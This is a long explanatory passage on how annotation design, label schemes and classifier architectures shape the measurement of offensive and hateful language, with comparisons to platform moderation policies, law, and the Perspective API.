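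In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments in context, annotators first identify what a comment implies. They then see a one-sentence summary of that implication and rate how far the author "seems to wish" for what the summary describes. The summary makes the question more precise, but annotators who have just spelled out the nastiest reading of a comment may struggle to believe its author meant something else.

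A direct test would randomly assign annotators to three groups and have them all label the same messages. The first group would answer only the intent question, the second would answer it before the offensiveness question, and the third would answer it after. Messages like the compliment about the router would be the most informative, because the questions about offensiveness and intent should get different answers. If a larger share of the third group than of the first thought the man meant to offend, the offensiveness question would be the likely cause.

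### What to test and what to record

High agreement can't rule out an effect of layout. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, model a label as a true value plus three kinds of error:

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

The label $Y_{ijt}$ that annotator $i$ gives text $j$ on occasion $t$ can differ from the true label $\mu_j$ because of the difficulty of the text ($\beta_j$), the annotator's lasting habits ($\rho_i$) and passing influences such as fatigue or distraction ($\sigma_{ijt}$). Hiring more annotators averages out their individual habits and lapses. But if they all use the same screen, and it makes them all slightly less likely to choose "offensive", the average will be too low however many there are. They may even agree more, because they share a bias.

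Researchers can detect such a bias only by comparing layouts. Before the main collection, they could randomly assign annotators to two reasonable versions of the task with the same texts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference in a label that about half the texts receive, they would need roughly 1,550 independent labels per version. They would probably need more, because labels from the same person are not independent. A third group given one of the two versions would show how much groups differ when the layout is the same. Kern and colleagues' experiment lacked this comparison.

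If the versions give different results, there may be no way to tell which is right. Kern and colleagues found that none of their five layouts was clearly best, and they recommend using several in the same collection so that neither the training labels nor the test labels depend on one design. Beck recommends showing texts in random order. This conflicts with active learning, which saves money by using the model to select which text people label next. Researchers who use active learning have to weigh the savings against possible order effects.

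Reiter and colleagues recommend comparing at least two designs for each candidate language model. Comparing two designs can reveal that the labels are unstable but can't show the full range of variation, so a study whose main result is a rate, such as the share of hateful posts on a site, should try more designs and report how much the rate varies.

The published dataset should include screenshots, the full definitions, the order of the questions and answer options, any rules that showed a question only after certain answers, and whether annotators could choose several labels or go back. Each label should come with an anonymous annotator number, the layout, the text's position in the sequence and the time taken. For a model's labels, Reiter and colleagues would also record the exact version, prompt, batch size, temperature (a setting that controls how much its answers vary) and date.

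Later researchers need these details to separate the effects of layout from differences between annotators. *Who and What?* (2026), a study of why annotators disagree about offensive and hateful language, does not account for the annotation setup or the order of the texts, and lists this as a limitation.

Comparisons within one dataset may be more reliable than absolute rates. If a layout lowers the hate rate by three points for both posts about women and posts about immigrants, the difference between the two rates stays the same. But Reiter and colleagues caution that this holds only if the layout affects both groups equally, which researchers would have to check.

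## What classifiers do with separate labels

A researcher who has separate labels for offensiveness, intent and group-targeting still has to decide how to train a classifier on them. The simplest method is to merge them before training, for instance by calling a post toxic if any of the three labels is positive. The classifier then has plenty of positive examples and only one output, so it can't make contradictory predictions about the same post. But a high toxicity score doesn't distinguish the insult to Martin from the compliment about the router, and later processing can't recover the difference.

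Merging the predictions instead of the training labels avoids this loss. A platform could train a classifier with three outputs, hide every post that is positive on any of them, and later switch to hiding only attacks on groups, without relabelling or retraining. Researchers can get separate outputs by training a cascade of classifiers, training one classifier with parallel outputs, or having a language model generate the labels one after another.

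### Cascades and the OffensEval scores

A cascade applies one classifier for each level of the annotation scheme, in order. With OLID's three levels, the first classifier predicts whether a tweet is offensive. If it is, the second predicts whether the offence has a target, and if so, the third predicts the type of target. Each classifier is trained only on tweets that were annotated at its level.

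Errors accumulate across the three classifiers. If each is right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right on about 61% of tweets (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85). The figure is 85% if they always fail on the same tweets, and 55% if no two ever fail on the same tweet.

These figures apply only to tweets that need all three answers. In OLID's test data, 620 of the 860 tweets are inoffensive and need one answer, 27 need two and 213 need three. A cascade with 85% accuracy at every level would label about 79% of the whole test set correctly, but it would do worse on targeted attacks than that overall figure suggests.

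About 800 teams signed up for OffensEval 2019, a competition based on OLID, and 115 submitted results (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019, *SemEval-2019 Task 6*). Swamy, Jamatia and colleagues entered a combination of six classifiers, and Soloveva's team entered a neural network whose output they adjusted using external databases. The next table gives both systems' macro F1 scores and those of a convolutional neural network that Zampieri and colleagues tested when they introduced OLID. The first row shows the scores of a program that always gives the most common label.

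| System | A: offensive? | B: targeted? | C: which target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common label | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| OLID's convolutional network | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Swamy and colleagues | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Soloveva's team | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.37 |

All three systems scored lowest on identifying the kind of target. The scores can't be multiplied like the 85% figures, because macro F1 is not the share of correct answers. They also don't measure how well a system would do if each level used the previous level's output. OffensEval's timetable shows that the organisers released the test tweets for each level only after submissions for the previous level had closed. At level B, every team therefore classified tweets that annotators had already labelled offensive, and a team's mistakes at level A did not affect its later scores.

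The published recall figures for OLID's convolutional network allow a rough estimate of how well a real cascade would perform. The network found 63% of the offensive tweets, recognised 90% of the targeted ones as targeted, and recognised 60% of the attacks on groups. If these rates were independent, a cascade would correctly label about 34% of the attacks on groups, or 27 of the 78 in the test data. It would also pass about 43 inoffensive tweets, wrongly flagged at level A, to later classifiers that had not been trained on inoffensive tweets.

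Much of the drop at level C comes from the mixed "other" class, which has only 395 training tweets. The network's F1 was 0.67 for groups and 0.75 for individuals, but zero for "other". Small test sets are another problem, since the one for level B has only 27 untargeted tweets. *SemEval-2020 Task 12* (2020) reports that the following year's competition used larger test sets at every level.

### Parallel outputs

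A classifier with parallel outputs reads a post once and answers every question at the same time. A shared part of the network turns the post into a list of numbers, and a small output for each question turns those numbers into a probability of "yes". Training reduces the summed loss:

$$L = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_k \, m_k \, \ell(y_k, p_k), \qquad \ell(y, p) = -\left[\, y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p) \,\right]$$

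Here $K$ is the number of questions, $y_k$ is the annotators' label for question $k$ (1 for yes, 0 for no), and $p_k$ is the classifier's probability of "yes". The function $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, which is close to zero for a confident right answer and very large for a confident wrong one. Researchers can set the weight $\lambda_k$ to make question $k$ count for more or less than the others. The mask $m_k$ is 1 if the post has a label for question $k$ and 0 if a gate left that label blank.

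Suppose annotators label the compliment about the router as offensive, unintended and group-targeting. The classifier gives a probability of 0.8 that the compliment is offensive, 0.6 that the man meant to offend and 0.9 that it targets a group. With equal weights and natural logarithms, the losses are about 0.22, 0.92 and 0.11. Most of the total comes from intent, so the next training step will mainly lower the probability that the man meant to offend.

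Sharing most of the network between labels helps when one label is scarce, because what the classifier learns about offensiveness can also help it recognise attacks on groups. But when two labels usually agree, the classifier may rely on the same features for both. If nearly every offensive post in the training data is also intended to offend, a swear word is good evidence for both labels, and training does little to make the classifier learn features that distinguish them.

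Unlike a cascade, this design can label a post group-targeting even if it labels the post inoffensive, which is correct for the polite proposal to keep immigrants out of the club. But if annotators judged group-targeting only in posts they had marked offensive, the training data contains no examples of inoffensive posts that target a group, and the classifier has to extrapolate from offensive ones.

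### Generating the labels as a sequence

Sap and colleagues used GPT and GPT-2, early language models from 2018 and 2019, to predict the labels in Social Bias Frames. They represented each possible answer as a special word and wrote the answers after the post in a fixed order: sexual content, offensiveness, intent and group-targeting. The name of the group, the implied stereotype and the author's likely membership of the group came next. The model learned to continue the sequence, with this loss:

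$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(w_i \mid w_{0:i-1})$$

$N$ is the number of tokens (words, parts of words or special markers) in the sequence, $w_i$ is the token at position $i$, and $p(w_i \mid w_{0:i-1})$ is the probability the model assigns to that token given all the earlier ones. Blank answers add nothing to the loss. The sum includes the words of the post, so the intent label has no more weight than any single word.

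A model that predicts the labels in parallel bases its probability of intent only on the post, while one that generates them in sequence also uses the offensiveness label it has just generated. This lets the model use the relationship between the labels, but a wrong offensiveness label can also lead to a wrong intent label.

The results are now mainly of historical interest. The table gives GPT-2's scores on the test posts, in percent.

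| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | 89.8 | 70.2 | 78.8 |
| Intent to offend | 90.8 | 69.2 | 78.6 |
| Group-targeting | 70.5 | 69.4 | 69.9 |

When GPT-2 labelled a post offensive, it was right about nine times in ten, but it missed three in ten offensive posts. It described stereotypes best when they shared words with the post. In one post, the writer complained about all-female casts and then admitted to having watched hundreds of films with no women. Annotators identified women as the targeted group, but the model identified no group.

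#### Answers that contradict each other

A model can label a post inoffensive and also label it offensive to a group, whether it outputs the labels one at a time or in parallel. The scheme's gate prevents annotators from giving this pair of answers.

Sap and colleagues tried to prevent label combinations that the scheme doesn't allow by using constrained decoding. After the model had generated its answers, they recalculated the probability of each label and searched for the most probable allowed combination. On the test posts, precision, recall and F1 for offensiveness, intent and group-targeting stayed the same to one decimal place.

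A search for the highest-scoring combination of labels can depend on how researchers score a question left blank. Suppose a classifier gives a 45% probability that a post is offensive and a 60% probability that it targets a group. If the probabilities are independent, "offensive and group-targeting" scores 0.45 × 0.60, or 0.27. The "inoffensive" label leaves the group question blank. If the blank counts as a "no", "inoffensive" scores 0.55 × 0.40, or 0.22, and the classifier labels the post offensive. If the blank has no effect on the score, "inoffensive" scores 0.55 and the classifier labels the post inoffensive.

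Constrained decoding makes a classifier's answers consistent with the labeling scheme, but not necessarily correct. If readers find the polite proposal about immigrants inoffensive, the rule also prevents the classifier from correctly labeling it as both inoffensive and group-targeting. A researcher looking for politely worded exclusion should therefore keep the "contradictory" answers and read some of the posts that received them.

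### Did the models learn intent?

GPT-2 reached an F1 score of 78.8 on offensiveness and 78.6 on intent. If the two labels nearly coincide, however, a model can do well on intent by learning to recognise only offensiveness.

If 550 of 1,000 posts are offensive, 500 deliberately and 50 by accident, a classifier that identifies offensive posts perfectly and gives the same answer for intent would have a precision of 500/550 and a recall of 100% on the intent label. Its F1 for intent would be 95%, even though it would mislabel all 50 accidental cases as deliberate.

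In one version of the experiment, Sap and colleagues had GPT-2 generate ten sets of labels for each post and kept the most probable set. On the posts they used for tuning, F1 rose to 80.5 for offensiveness but was only 75.3 for intent. The precision and recall figures imply that the model labelled some posts offensive but not intended to offend, though they don't show whether it chose the right posts.

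Prabhumoye, Kocielnik and colleagues (2021), in *Few-shot Instruction Prompts for Pretrained Language Models to Detect Social Biases*, asked about each label separately so that their models couldn't copy an earlier answer. They gave MT-NLG, a language model with 530 billion parameters, the annotators' question and 32 labelled posts, then compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word. Half the example posts were positive for the label, and all resembled the post being classified. The researchers also tested lists of offensive keywords.

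In the next table, AUC is the percentage chance that a classifier ranks a random positive post above a random negative one, so 50 is no better than guessing. The F1 scores in the last row follow from the share of positive posts in the test data.

| Method | Offensiveness, F1 / AUC | Intent, F1 / AUC | Group-targeting, F1 / AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-NLG with 32 examples | 82.2 / 78.6 | 79.8 / 76.6 | 73.7 / 76.7 |
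| Best keyword list | 70.9 / 58.3 | 67.2 / 56.9 | 57.2 / 55.5 |
| "Yes" for every post | 73.3 / 50.0 | 69.4 / 50.0 | 58.3 / 50.0 |

A keyword list and a program that always answers "yes" both score nearly as well on intent as on offensiveness, though neither uses any information about an author's purpose. Similar scores for the two labels are therefore expected on this dataset, whether or not a model has learned to recognise intent.

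MT-NLG's F1 was higher than GPT-2's on all three labels, but the comparison may not be fair, because a high F1 is easier to reach when a larger share of posts is positive. Prabhumoye and colleagues report that 57.8% of the test posts are offensive, while Sap and colleagues report 42.2% for their tuning posts. Random portions of one dataset should not differ so much, so the two teams may have combined the annotators' answers differently.

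A better test would use only offensive posts and measure how well a model separates the deliberately offensive ones from the rest. A model that reused its offensiveness label as its intent label would mislabel every unintentionally offensive post. The published scores for GPT-2 and MT-NLG don't include this test.

### Definitions in place of training labels

Prabhumoye and colleagues used the question annotators were asked as the definition in their prompt. Researchers now often write a longer definition and ask a language model to apply it, with few examples or none. They can change the definition in a minute, but relabeling a training set may take months.

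The examples in a prompt can still outweigh the definition. When Prabhumoye and colleagues reversed every label in their examples, the models' answers were correct only a little more than a third of the time. MT-NLG also did poorly with a definition and correctly labelled examples when classifying posts from a separate collection of offensive posts as targeted or untargeted. Its prompt included 32 examples from that collection, but its macro F1 was only 0.36. Always answering "targeted" would have scored about 0.46.

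#### "All of these" and "any of these"

Changing "and" to "or" in a definition can greatly change which tweets count as hate speech. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) includes the prompts from its experiments on Davidson and colleagues' three-class tweet dataset. Under one prompt, a model should label a tweet as hate speech only if it targets a protected group, has a derogatory or hostile tone, and is intended to humiliate, insult or demean the group's members. The next table compares this rule, which requires all three conditions, with one that accepts any of them.

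| Message | Protected target | Derogatory wording | Intent to demean | All three | Any one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Belgians are a useless lot, and I hope they all read this." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "You fixed the router yourself? Amazing, for a woman!" | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| "You're a fool, Martin, and your band is worse." | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| "You're the type who reads the manual first." | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
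| "You daft old goat, you've beaten me again!" | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The strict rule selects only open hostility to a group, while the loose one also selects clumsy praise, personal insults, a failed sneer and banter. The prompt lists nationality as a protected trait but not age, so the attack on pensioners in earlier examples would not count as hate speech. The table therefore uses Belgians instead.

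Mistakes about the conditions also lead to different errors under the two rules. Suppose a model judges each condition correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others. Under the strict rule, it would recognise about 73% of posts that meet all three conditions, because it has to judge all three correctly. Under the loose rule, it would wrongly flag about 27% of posts that meet none of them, because a single mistake is enough to flag a post.

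Shen and colleagues' prompts don't quite match the labels they use to score the answers. Davidson and colleagues' definition required either hatred towards a group or an intent to demean its members, whereas Shen and colleagues' prompts require both hostility and intent. A model that follows its prompt could therefore label some text differently from the original annotators, such as a compliment to Belgians meant as a sneer, or contempt that the writer never thought of as an insult.

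For comments from Wikipedia discussions, the same researchers used a prompt that defines a comment as toxic if it belongs to any of six categories, including obscenity, threats, personal insults and hatred of a protected group. They also gave examples to the model that checks the answers, but the labels on these examples are hard to derive from the definitions. "Stay out of it, it's none of your business" is labeled unsafe, whereas a comment telling two named editors to get a life is labeled safe. Such examples may help a model match the original annotators, but they make the written definition less clear.

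### How well models apply a definition

A more detailed definition of hate speech doesn't reliably help a language model classify it. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, broke published definitions into 14 elements, such as the target and the possible consequences. They then tested three language models on three datasets, giving the models definitions of varying detail but no labelled examples. The choice of definition affected scores differently across models, so a researcher who has found the best wording for one model has to test it again on the next.

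Training a model on human labels can still work better than giving it a written definition. *SMARTER* (Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé, 2025) gave models definitions of hate, offensive and normal posts and tested them on HateXplain, a collection of about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab. GPT-5-chat reached a macro F1 of 0.62. Two much smaller open models reached 0.72 after training on all the labelled data, and one of them reached 0.64 after training on about 6% of it. Adding examples to the prompt sometimes lowered scores. With 16 examples, GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 0.50 to 0.29.

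Part of the gap may reflect the annotators' habits rather than the models' understanding. A model trained on thousands of labels learns those habits, including any that depart from the definition, as may have happened with I2-Hate. GPT-5-chat could lose points for applying the definition more faithfully than the crowd workers did. To find out, researchers would need experts to recheck the posts where GPT-5-chat and the workers disagreed.

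*From Triage to Impact* has 300 Persian posts in each of four classes: offensive, hateful, dangerous and not harmful. In a 2026 test of eight models, the larger ones did better at choosing among these classes. Grok 4.6 scored highest, with a macro F1 of 0.83, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each scored about 0.80 or slightly less. A small Qwen3 model scored lowest, at 0.48. Grok's macro F1 fell to 0.66 on naming the targeted group from a list of 12.

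These scores measure agreement with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which supplied the reference labels. The check on 100 posts supports using those labels, which had a macro F1 of 0.89 against the final human labels for the four classes. But the researchers also used the annotation prompts to remove newly collected posts that fitted none of the intended categories, which may have left an easier set than a moderator would see. As at OffensEval, they tested identification of the targeted group only on posts whose reference label was harmful, so mistakes about harmfulness don't lower the scores for identifying the group.

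The same benchmark includes a modern test of generating labels in sequence. The models rated the severity of each post on a four-step scale, either directly or after working through the target, tactics and other details. All eight models agreed more closely with the reference labels when they worked through the details first, as measured by a kappa that treats near misses as smaller errors. But macro F1 rose for five models and fell for three, including Grok. Working through the details first seems to have prevented large mistakes about severity more reliably than small ones.

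#### When the class is rare

Small models can fail badly at separating hate from offence. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters misclassified 41% of Davidson and colleagues' tweets when deciding whether each was hate speech. Only about 5% of those tweets are hateful, so flagging none of them would have given an error rate of about 5%. Even if the model missed every hateful tweet, it must have wrongly flagged about 36% of all the tweets as hate.

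Errors on a rare class also distort estimates of how common it is. If $\theta$ is the true share of hateful posts, the share that a classifier flags is

$$q = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,\theta$$

A classifier's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of hateful posts it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of other posts it flags. If the TPR is 90%, the FPR is 10% and 5% of posts are hateful, the classifier flags 14% of posts, nearly three times the true rate. A researcher who knows the TPR and FPR can use them to calculate the true rate, $\theta$, from the share of posts flagged.

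The correction depends heavily on the FPR. If the researcher assumed an FPR of 12% when it was actually 10%, the corrected estimate would be 2.6%, about half the true rate. Overestimating the TPR by two points would barely change the result. Shen and colleagues derive the same asymmetry for estimates of how often a language model fails, and find that errors in the FPR matter most when failures are rare.

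A small sample of human labels may not be enough to estimate the false positive rate accurately. Feng and colleagues used two samples of 25 tweets to test one language model as a judge of another's labels. The judge's estimated false positive rate was 53% in one sample and zero in the other. They chose these samples to show how such tests can go wrong, but anyone checking a classifier on 25 posts could have drawn either one.

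### Separate categories, single answers

Many safety classifiers already include some of the distinctions that annotation schemes make. The Wikipedia prompt separates personal insults from hatred of protected groups, and the prompt that Shen and colleagues used to check chatbot responses lists "insulting behavior" and "discriminatory behavior" among 19 kinds of unsafe content. But both prompts require the model to answer with a single digit, 1 or 0, which merges the separately defined categories into one label.

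The choice of which labels to count can matter more than the quality of the classifier. In the HateCheck test, OpenAI's moderation service raised far fewer false alarms when the researchers counted only its hate categories. They could not have made this correction if the service had returned only a single number.

Asking the model for a separate digit for each category would preserve the difference between an insult and an attack on a group, although putting several questions in one prompt can change the answers. Even correct answers for all six categories in the Wikipedia prompt would not show whether the author of an insult meant to offend, because only the threat category mentions intent, and there it means intent to harm or intimidate.

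## What the distinctions change for moderators and users

A moderator reviewing a reported post has to decide whether it breaks a rule, which one, and what should happen to the post and its author. Group-targeting matters most for the choice of rule, because platforms usually have one rule for hate and another for harassment. Intent matters for penalties and for exceptions, such as the one for people who quote a slur to condemn it. Offensiveness is most useful to users who want to filter their own feeds, since few rules forbid offence as such. X warns in *Abuse and Harassment* (2024) that it won't act against every insulting term, even though some people may find the words offensive.

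### Hate rule or harassment rule

Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy, which covers Facebook, Instagram and Threads, defines hateful conduct as a direct attack on people over a protected characteristic. The insult to Martin does not involve a protected characteristic, so only a rule on bullying could apply to it. According to Meta's *LGBTQ+ safety policies*, the company treats public figures and private individuals differently to allow criticism of people in the news. TikTok (2024) also allows some negative comments about public figures but removes hate speech against them. TikTok may therefore allow a user to call a government minister a fool, but not to use a racial slur against the same minister.

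The next table applies the text of Meta's policy to four invented messages.

| Message | Breaks the hateful conduct rule? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Belgians are a useless lot." | Yes | It insults people as useless over their national origin |
| "Pensioners are a useless lot." | No | Age counts only alongside another protected characteristic |
| "With respect, I believe our club should not admit Belgians." | Yes | It calls for social exclusion |
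| "With respect, I believe our club should not admit immigrants." | No | Meta protects immigrants only from the most severe attacks |

Politeness doesn't change the answers about the club. To enforce this rule, a classifier has to recognise polite exclusion, but gated annotation schemes leave it unlabelled when annotators find the text inoffensive. A yes-or-no label for group-targeting isn't enough, because whether Meta allows a post depends on the group and the kind of attack. For example, Meta allows people to call others mentally ill or abnormal because of their gender or sexual orientation, but not because of their religion.

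YouTube's *Hate speech policy* lists age and immigration status as protected, so it covers pensioners and immigrants. Its reviewers would still have to judge whether "useless" or a polite proposal amounts to promoting hatred. Labels that name the group attacked would be useful to both platforms, and would remain useful if either policy changed.

The two kinds of rule also overlap. YouTube says its separate harassment rule covers prolonged insults or slurs against one person over physical traits or protected group status. The Future of Free Speech (2023), a free-expression think tank, reports that the company added such a provision in 2019. A campaign of slurs against one person can therefore break both rules. Annotators can record this only if they may choose both "individual" and "group", as in the Contextual Abuse Dataset.

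Annotators don't need to know whether the victim belongs to the targeted group. YouTube's examples of hate speech include shouting at someone that members of a protected group are pests, whether or not that person is a member.

### What platforms do with intent

Wang and colleagues argue that, under most platform policies and legal definitions, whether content is abusive depends on a person's state of mind, usually the speaker's. The platforms' texts give intent a smaller role. Wang and colleagues cite TikTok as a platform that describes hate speech as intentional, but the definition they quote covers content that "intends to or does" attack people over protected attributes. Under that wording, intent is sufficient but not necessary, so both failed and unintended attacks would count. The Future of Free Speech quotes a similar definition from TikTok's earlier guidelines. In the version that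 took effect in May 2024, TikTok's general statement of its hate rule covers explicit or implicit attacks on a protected group and does not mention intent.

| Platform | Examples that don't turn on the author's purpose | Where purpose or intention matters |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, hateful conduct | Dehumanising comparisons, calls for exclusion | Condemning, reporting or reclaiming; some swearing "with intent to insult" |
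| YouTube, hate speech | Claims that a group is inferior or subhuman | Content whose purpose is to incite hatred; educational and artistic exceptions |
| TikTok, 2024 | Explicit or implicit attacks on protected groups | Quoting hateful organisations; publishing someone's personal details |
| X, harassment, 2024 | Unwanted sexual discussion of someone's body | "Malicious" targeting; banter between friends; condemning harmful behaviour |

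Most entries in the middle column concern content, so a moderator can apply them without guessing what the author intended or asking whether anyone took offence.

In the exceptions, intent usually works in the author's favour, but the author has to make it clear. Meta allows people to quote a slur to condemn it, or to use one about themselves, but may remove the post if their intention is unclear. AbuseEval's rule for unclear tweets is the opposite, so a platform with Meta's policy that trained a classifier on AbuseEval would teach it the wrong default.

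Meta's policy requires people to make their intent clear when they condemn or reclaim slurs. An earlier version also required this when people used gender-exclusive language about membership of a support group or cursed a gender after a break-up. The current version no longer requires it in those cases and allows a wider range of such speech, including insulting language in discussions of immigration or transgender rights.

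Some platforms judge intent by visible evidence. YouTube accepts an educational purpose only if the context appears in the video's images or audio, and a note in the title or description is not enough. TikTok acknowledges that intent can be subjective and uses "objective indicators" such as captions and hashtags to decide whether someone published personal details maliciously. These tests are easier to apply consistently, but they favour people who know the rules. A user who reposts a racist message with only the word "Unbelievable" may think the condemnation is obvious and not realise that a platform could require clearer evidence.

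X says it sometimes needs to hear from the person addressed before it acts, because friends may use words with each other that look abusive to an outsider. The recipient of "You daft old goat" can tell the company whether the remark was friendly, which annotators could only guess. This doesn't work for attacks on groups, because one pensioner can't consent to an insult on behalf of all the others.

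The published penalties depend little on intent. X lists the severity of the violation, whether the post targeted someone, and the author's record as factors in choosing a penalty, though it says the list is incomplete. YouTube usually gives first-time offenders a warning, which expires after 90 days if they take a short training course and don't break the same policy again. It can terminate a channel that gets three strikes within 90 days.

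These graduated penalties protect authors who offend unintentionally, without requiring moderators to judge intent. The man who admired the router repair would, at worst, get a warning that the platform considers his remark demeaning. If he posted twenty more like it after the warning, he could hardly say he hadn't known. Both companies do consider purpose when they judge a whole account, and hundreds of posts are much better evidence of purpose than one. X may suspend accounts dedicated to harassing people, and YouTube may close channels dedicated to breaking a policy.

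Platforms can also limit the reach of content without removing it. TikTok may keep content that "indirectly demeans protected groups" out of its main recommendation feed. This is a plausible treatment for the compliment about the router, which targets a group but shows no hostility. By contrast, the advertising version of Meta's *Hateful Conduct* rule bans slurs regardless of context or the advertiser's intent, including uses that the company allows in ordinary posts.

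### Intent and effect in law

Criminal law puts more weight on intent. The Rabat Plan of Action, which experts adopted in 2012 after a series of UN workshops, sets a high threshold for treating speech as criminal incitement to hatred. A court should consider the context, the speaker, the intent, the content and form of the speech, its reach, and the likelihood of harm. Negligence and recklessness are not enough. The EU's 2008 framework decision on racism and xenophobia requires member states to punish intentional public incitement to violence or hatred against a group defined by race, colour, religion, descent or national or ethnic origin, or against a member of such a group.

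Neither text makes the crime depend on whether a reader felt offended, or on whether violence followed. An offensiveness label is therefore poor evidence of a crime. A group-targeting label is more relevant, but the groups listed in these texts differ from those listed by the platforms. The EU decision doesn't mention sex, disability or sexual orientation, although national laws may cover more groups.

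Outside criminal law, effect can be enough. The EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000, which applies to areas such as employment and education, defines harassment as unwanted conduct related to racial or ethnic origin with the "purpose or effect" of violating a person's dignity and creating a hostile or degrading environment. An employee's demeaning jokes about a colleague's ethnicity can meet that definition even if he only wanted a laugh. The difference makes sense because a criminal conviction condemns the offender, while rules on discrimination at work exist largely to protect the person affected.

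### Quoted and reclaimed slurs

People who quote or reclaim slurs are most at risk when a system merges the labels. Their posts contain words used in attacks, and often name a protected group, but don't attack anyone in it. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) includes both kinds of user among those harmed by the errors of Jigsaw's Perspective, which mislabelled most of HateCheck's reclaimed slurs.

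The text of a post may not be enough to label a reclaimed slur correctly. Suppose 100 people post "We [slur]s look after each other", 80 of them members of the group and 20 outsiders mocking it. If the correct label depends on who is speaking, a classifier given only the words has to treat all 100 posts alike. Leaving them up misses 20 insults, and removing them silences 80 group members. More training data can't reduce the errors below 20, because the text doesn't show who wrote it.

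Annotators have the same problem, so a scheme for such posts should either tell them who wrote the text or ask for two labels, one for each kind of author. With two labels, nobody has to guess, but a platform would still need to know which label applied. Hartmann and colleagues warn that collecting data on speakers and targets creates privacy risks for the people least able to bear them. They suggest that a classifier without this context should report that it is missing, instead of giving a score as if context didn't matter.

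TikTok (2020) acknowledged that communities were reclaiming words once used to demean them, and said it was training its moderators to understand such uses. Moderators can look at an author's profile and the surrounding conversation, but they risk relying on stereotypes about who belongs to a group.

Counterspeech raises a different problem, which involves the philosophical distinction between using a word and mentioning it. Someone who calls a neighbour a slur uses the word, while someone who writes "He called my neighbour a [slur], and nobody on the bus objected" only mentions it. Hartmann and colleagues cite Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), who found that language-processing systems that fail to distinguish use from mention censor counterspeech, and that teaching them the distinction helps.

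Kiritchenko and colleagues note reports from Black activists that Facebook deleted posts about their own experiences of racism. People who share encounters with racism "are silenced online by humans and machines", according to the title of a 2024 paper by Lee, Gligorić and colleagues, which Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) cite in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*. Human review therefore won't fully solve the problem unless the guidelines tell reviewers what to look for.

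A general question about intent to offend could make matters worse. Someone who writes "Only a coward would call her a [slur]" probably wants to offend the coward, so a careful annotator would answer yes. A moderator who relied on that label would deny the writer the exception for condemning hate, which depends on whether the writer endorses the attack on the group. AbuseEval's rule about quotations uses roughly this test, as does the "judgemental" label in the EXIST competition on sexism. Annotators can often judge endorsement from the text, and using this test protects people who condemn bigots rudely as well as those who do so politely.

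### Perspective: six attributes, one score

Users of a tool with separate outputs can still end up with a single label, as with Perspective. It returns scores for toxicity, severe toxicity, insult, threat, profanity and identity attack, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it. Eighteen critiqued the tool, and the researchers sorted the other 223 by use.

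| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| A classifier to compare with others | 83 |
| Testing the output of language models | 61 |
| Measuring toxicity in online discussion | 50 |
| Filtering the text used to train language models | 29 |

According to Hartmann and colleagues, downstream work kept only the toxicity score and turned it into a yes or no with an improvised threshold. Some researchers studying hate speech did use the identity attack score, usually acknowledging that identity attacks and hate speech differ. Others used the toxicity score to answer questions about hate speech or political incivility without mentioning the mismatch. When one team compared the scores with human labels for incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress, no threshold gave an F1 above 0.33.

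The toxicity score itself mixed a comment's manner with its effect. Jigsaw publicly defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make people leave a discussion", but either one was enough under the instructions to annotators. The polite proposal to keep immigrants out of a club might drive several people from a discussion without being rude, so it could be toxic under the instructions but not under the public definition.

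The effect also depends on who reads the text. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic content from people's feeds reduced the time they spent on social media. The same comment may drive some readers away and keep others there to argue.

Mistakes in the toxicity score also affected language models. Developers who used the score to filter training data removed reclaimed slurs and African American English more often than other text, which left their models with fewer examples of how people who use this language really talk. Some developers then tested the finished models with Perspective, but it made the same mistakes as the filter, so the tests couldn't show what was missing.

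Results also changed when Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing it. Rescoring one collection of prompts with a later version moved about 10,000 from toxic to non-toxic and 232 the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. A researcher tracking toxicity over those years could have mistaken the update for a real decline in toxic language.

Jigsaw will close Perspective on 31 December 2026. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so that later researchers can at least compare new tools with it. They want any successor to come with an exact statement of what it measures and where that measure stops applying, and to take account of who is speaking, who is the target and what came before. Separate scores alone wouldn't achieve this. None of Perspective's six scores measured whether an author meant to offend, and a score for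 identity attacks is of little use to a platform that hides every comment scoring above 0.7 for toxicity.

### Hate and offence on Twitter

Tonneau and colleagues ran the largest test of the distinction between hate and mere offence, in a study of how Twitter (now X) enforced its own rules. They started with all 375 million public tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022, captured about ten minutes after posting. They sampled 540,000 of these, drawn from eight languages and from four countries where English is the main language on Twitter.

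Three trained native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral. Hateful tweets attacked a protected group or promoted violence against it. Offensive tweets were abusive, profane or insulting but didn't target a protected group, so Twitter's hateful conduct policy didn't prohibit them. Agreement between annotators, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.50. The first author checked every tweet that at least one annotator had called hateful. The scheme had no separate question about intent.

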